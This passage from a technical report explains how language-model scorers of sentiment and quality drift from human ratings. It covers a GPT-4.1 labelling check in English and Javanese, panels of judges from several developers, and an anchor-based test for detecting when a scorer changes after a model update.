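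They then looked for features that the judges and people weighed differently. One candidate was a sentiment rating from 0 to 5 that a language model gave each answer. On the rated answers, all six judges rewarded a measure of positive sentiment less than people did, with coefficients from −0.12 to −0.31. Two other sentiment measures had positive coefficients for every judge, but most were not statistically significant. The measures probably overlap, so each coefficient is hard to interpret alone. The study used sentiment only to explain quality ratings and did not check the sentiment ratings against human ones.

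The method could still help with sentiment scores. The features could record whether a review is mixed, how long it is, and whether a model from the scorer's family wrote it. The coefficient for the last feature would estimate how much higher or lower the scorer rates its family's text than other text that people rate the same. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the results can mislead if the formula leaves out an important feature, and that their coefficients describe associations, not causes.

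### A check in English and Javanese

Human checks are especially important in languages with little training text. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of three small models to make their writing more positive or negative in 11 languages. GPT-4.1 labelled the resulting text positive, negative or neutral.

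To check GPT-4.1, the researchers drew 150 texts in English and 150 in Javanese, with 50 for each label it had given. One of the researchers labelled the English texts, and a volunteer native speaker labelled the Javanese ones. Neither saw GPT-4.1's labels. The table shows the human labels in each group of 50.

| GPT-4.1's label | English: negative | English: neutral | English: positive | Javanese: negative | Javanese: neutral | Javanese: positive |
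|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 47 | 3 | 0 | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1 | 48 | 1 | 9 | 35 | 6 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 50 | 7 | 7 | 36 |

GPT-4.1 matched the annotator on 97% of the English texts and 78% of the Javanese ones. In Javanese, its label was too favourable 23 times and too harsh 10 times. Of the 50 texts it labelled positive, 7 (14%) were negative, while 2% of the texts it labelled negative were positive. The researchers play down those 7 errors, which are the most serious kind, by reporting them out of all 150 texts.

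These counts can correct a total. Suppose GPT-4.1 labels 1,000 similar Javanese texts, calling 500 positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative. The estimated number that the annotator would call positive is

500 × 36/50 + 300 × 6/50 + 200 × 1/50 = 400

The same calculation raises the negative count from 200 to 308. With only 50 texts behind each row, both estimates are rough.

The check used one annotator per language, so it can't show how often two Javanese speakers would disagree, and some of the 33 mismatches may not be GPT-4.1's mistakes. Three labels are too coarse to show whether GPT-4.1 would give mild praise a 0.60 or a 0.90, and none of them covered mixed text, since the instructions asked for the "dominant sentiment". The other nine languages weren't checked this way, and the researchers caution that GPT-4.1 may judge sentiment less reliably in languages such as Sundanese.

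### Changing the prompt or the scorers

Some errors are easier to prevent than to correct. Probability-weighted scores reduce ties, and pairwise scoring can improve a ranking, but neither removes systematic bias.

A prompt can state how to combine praise and criticism, for example by telling the model to follow the customer's overall verdict if there is one. This settles an ambiguity in reviews like the blender review. The people who rate the sample should use the same rule, as Laurent and colleagues' annotators did.

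The model may not apply the rule as intended, though. The baseball prompt that warned against overreacting to minor complaints seems mostly to have raised all the scores a little. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a stricter prompt that told a Gemini model to choose the lower score when unsure between two. The model's average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. Because wording can shift the whole scale, the error needs to be measured again after any change to the prompt.

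Another precaution is to exclude scorers from the same family as the model that wrote the text. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses a panel of judges from several developers and can drop any judge that shares a developer with the model under test. Dropping these judges changed no rankings and moved no model's score by more than 0.016. On the science questions, removing a judge couldn't have changed the scores, because all three judges agreed about every answer.

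Excluding scorers made by the writer model's developer also misses preference leakage between companies. It can introduce an error too, because different panels then score different models' texts. Suppose GPT scores every text 0.08 too high, Gemini 0.05 and Claude 0.02. OpenAI's texts, scored by Claude and Gemini, would score 0.035 too high on average, while Anthropic's, scored by GPT and Gemini, would score 0.065 too high. Identical reviews would then differ by 0.03 depending on which company's model wrote them. Using human ratings to correct each scorer's bias first would prevent this.

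Averaging scores from several developers' models works well when the models have opposite biases. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's panels, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18), while the small model SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (+0.23). The correlation between length and the panel's average score was only 0.01.

Averaging does not remove a bias that the scorers share, however. Most of Lyu and Thompson's set-ups were too harsh, and Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges' biases overlapped considerably. Adding scorers can also make the result less reliable. In *CoEval*, a panel of two judges had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and adding two judges that agreed less with the others lowered it to 0.40.

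Apartsin and Aperstein also tried giving more weight to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel. This neutralised judges that answered at random. But when five bad judges with the same systematic error joined four good ones, the bad judges received all the weight and the ranking reversed. The weighting also would not remove a positive drift that every scorer shared.

### Rechecking after an update

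Developers update and retire models, and an update can change the scores even when the texts stay the same. If a company's average sentiment score falls from 0.74 to 0.68, its customers may be less happy, or the model may now give the same text a lower score.

Li's method distinguishes changes in the scorer from changes in the texts by using a fixed set of human-rated texts, called anchors. The current scorer rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new text. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the average gap between score and rating must come from the scorer.

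The method works like a series of bets that the scorer has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor it becomes

new stake = old stake × (1 + *λ* × (starting gap − current gap))

The starting gap is the average over all anchors before monitoring began, and *λ*, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier results. This stake grows if the scorer becomes harsher, and a second stake, with the sign reversed, grows if it becomes more lenient. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair and each stake stays at 1 on average, so the probability that a given stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If an alarm is raised when either stake reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm for a single sentiment score is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

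Repeating an ordinary significance test after every anchor does not protect against false alarms. In Li's tests on ratings of chatbot answers, it raised one in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li also tested a real change of model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on most criteria. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five texts, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 texts. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twenty texts, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

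Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a test with a larger, artificial change in the judge, the sparse set-up wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for falling scores went off long before the anchors showed that the judge had changed.

A company that knows about an update in advance can run a simpler check by having the old and new versions score all 200 of its randomly sampled, human-rated reviews and comparing the averages. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, the average change has a standard error of about 0.006, so a shift of 0.02 would be detectable. The company should then recalculate its correction, because the previous one, 0.08, applied to the old scorer.

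Individual scores can change even when the average is stable. On the correctness criterion, the switch between Gemini models moved the average by only 0.008 but changed 30% of the individual scores. Anchors also reveal changes only for the kinds of text they include, so a set of short human-written reviews could miss a change in how the scorer treats long or model-written ones. Human standards can shift too, and Li recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time.
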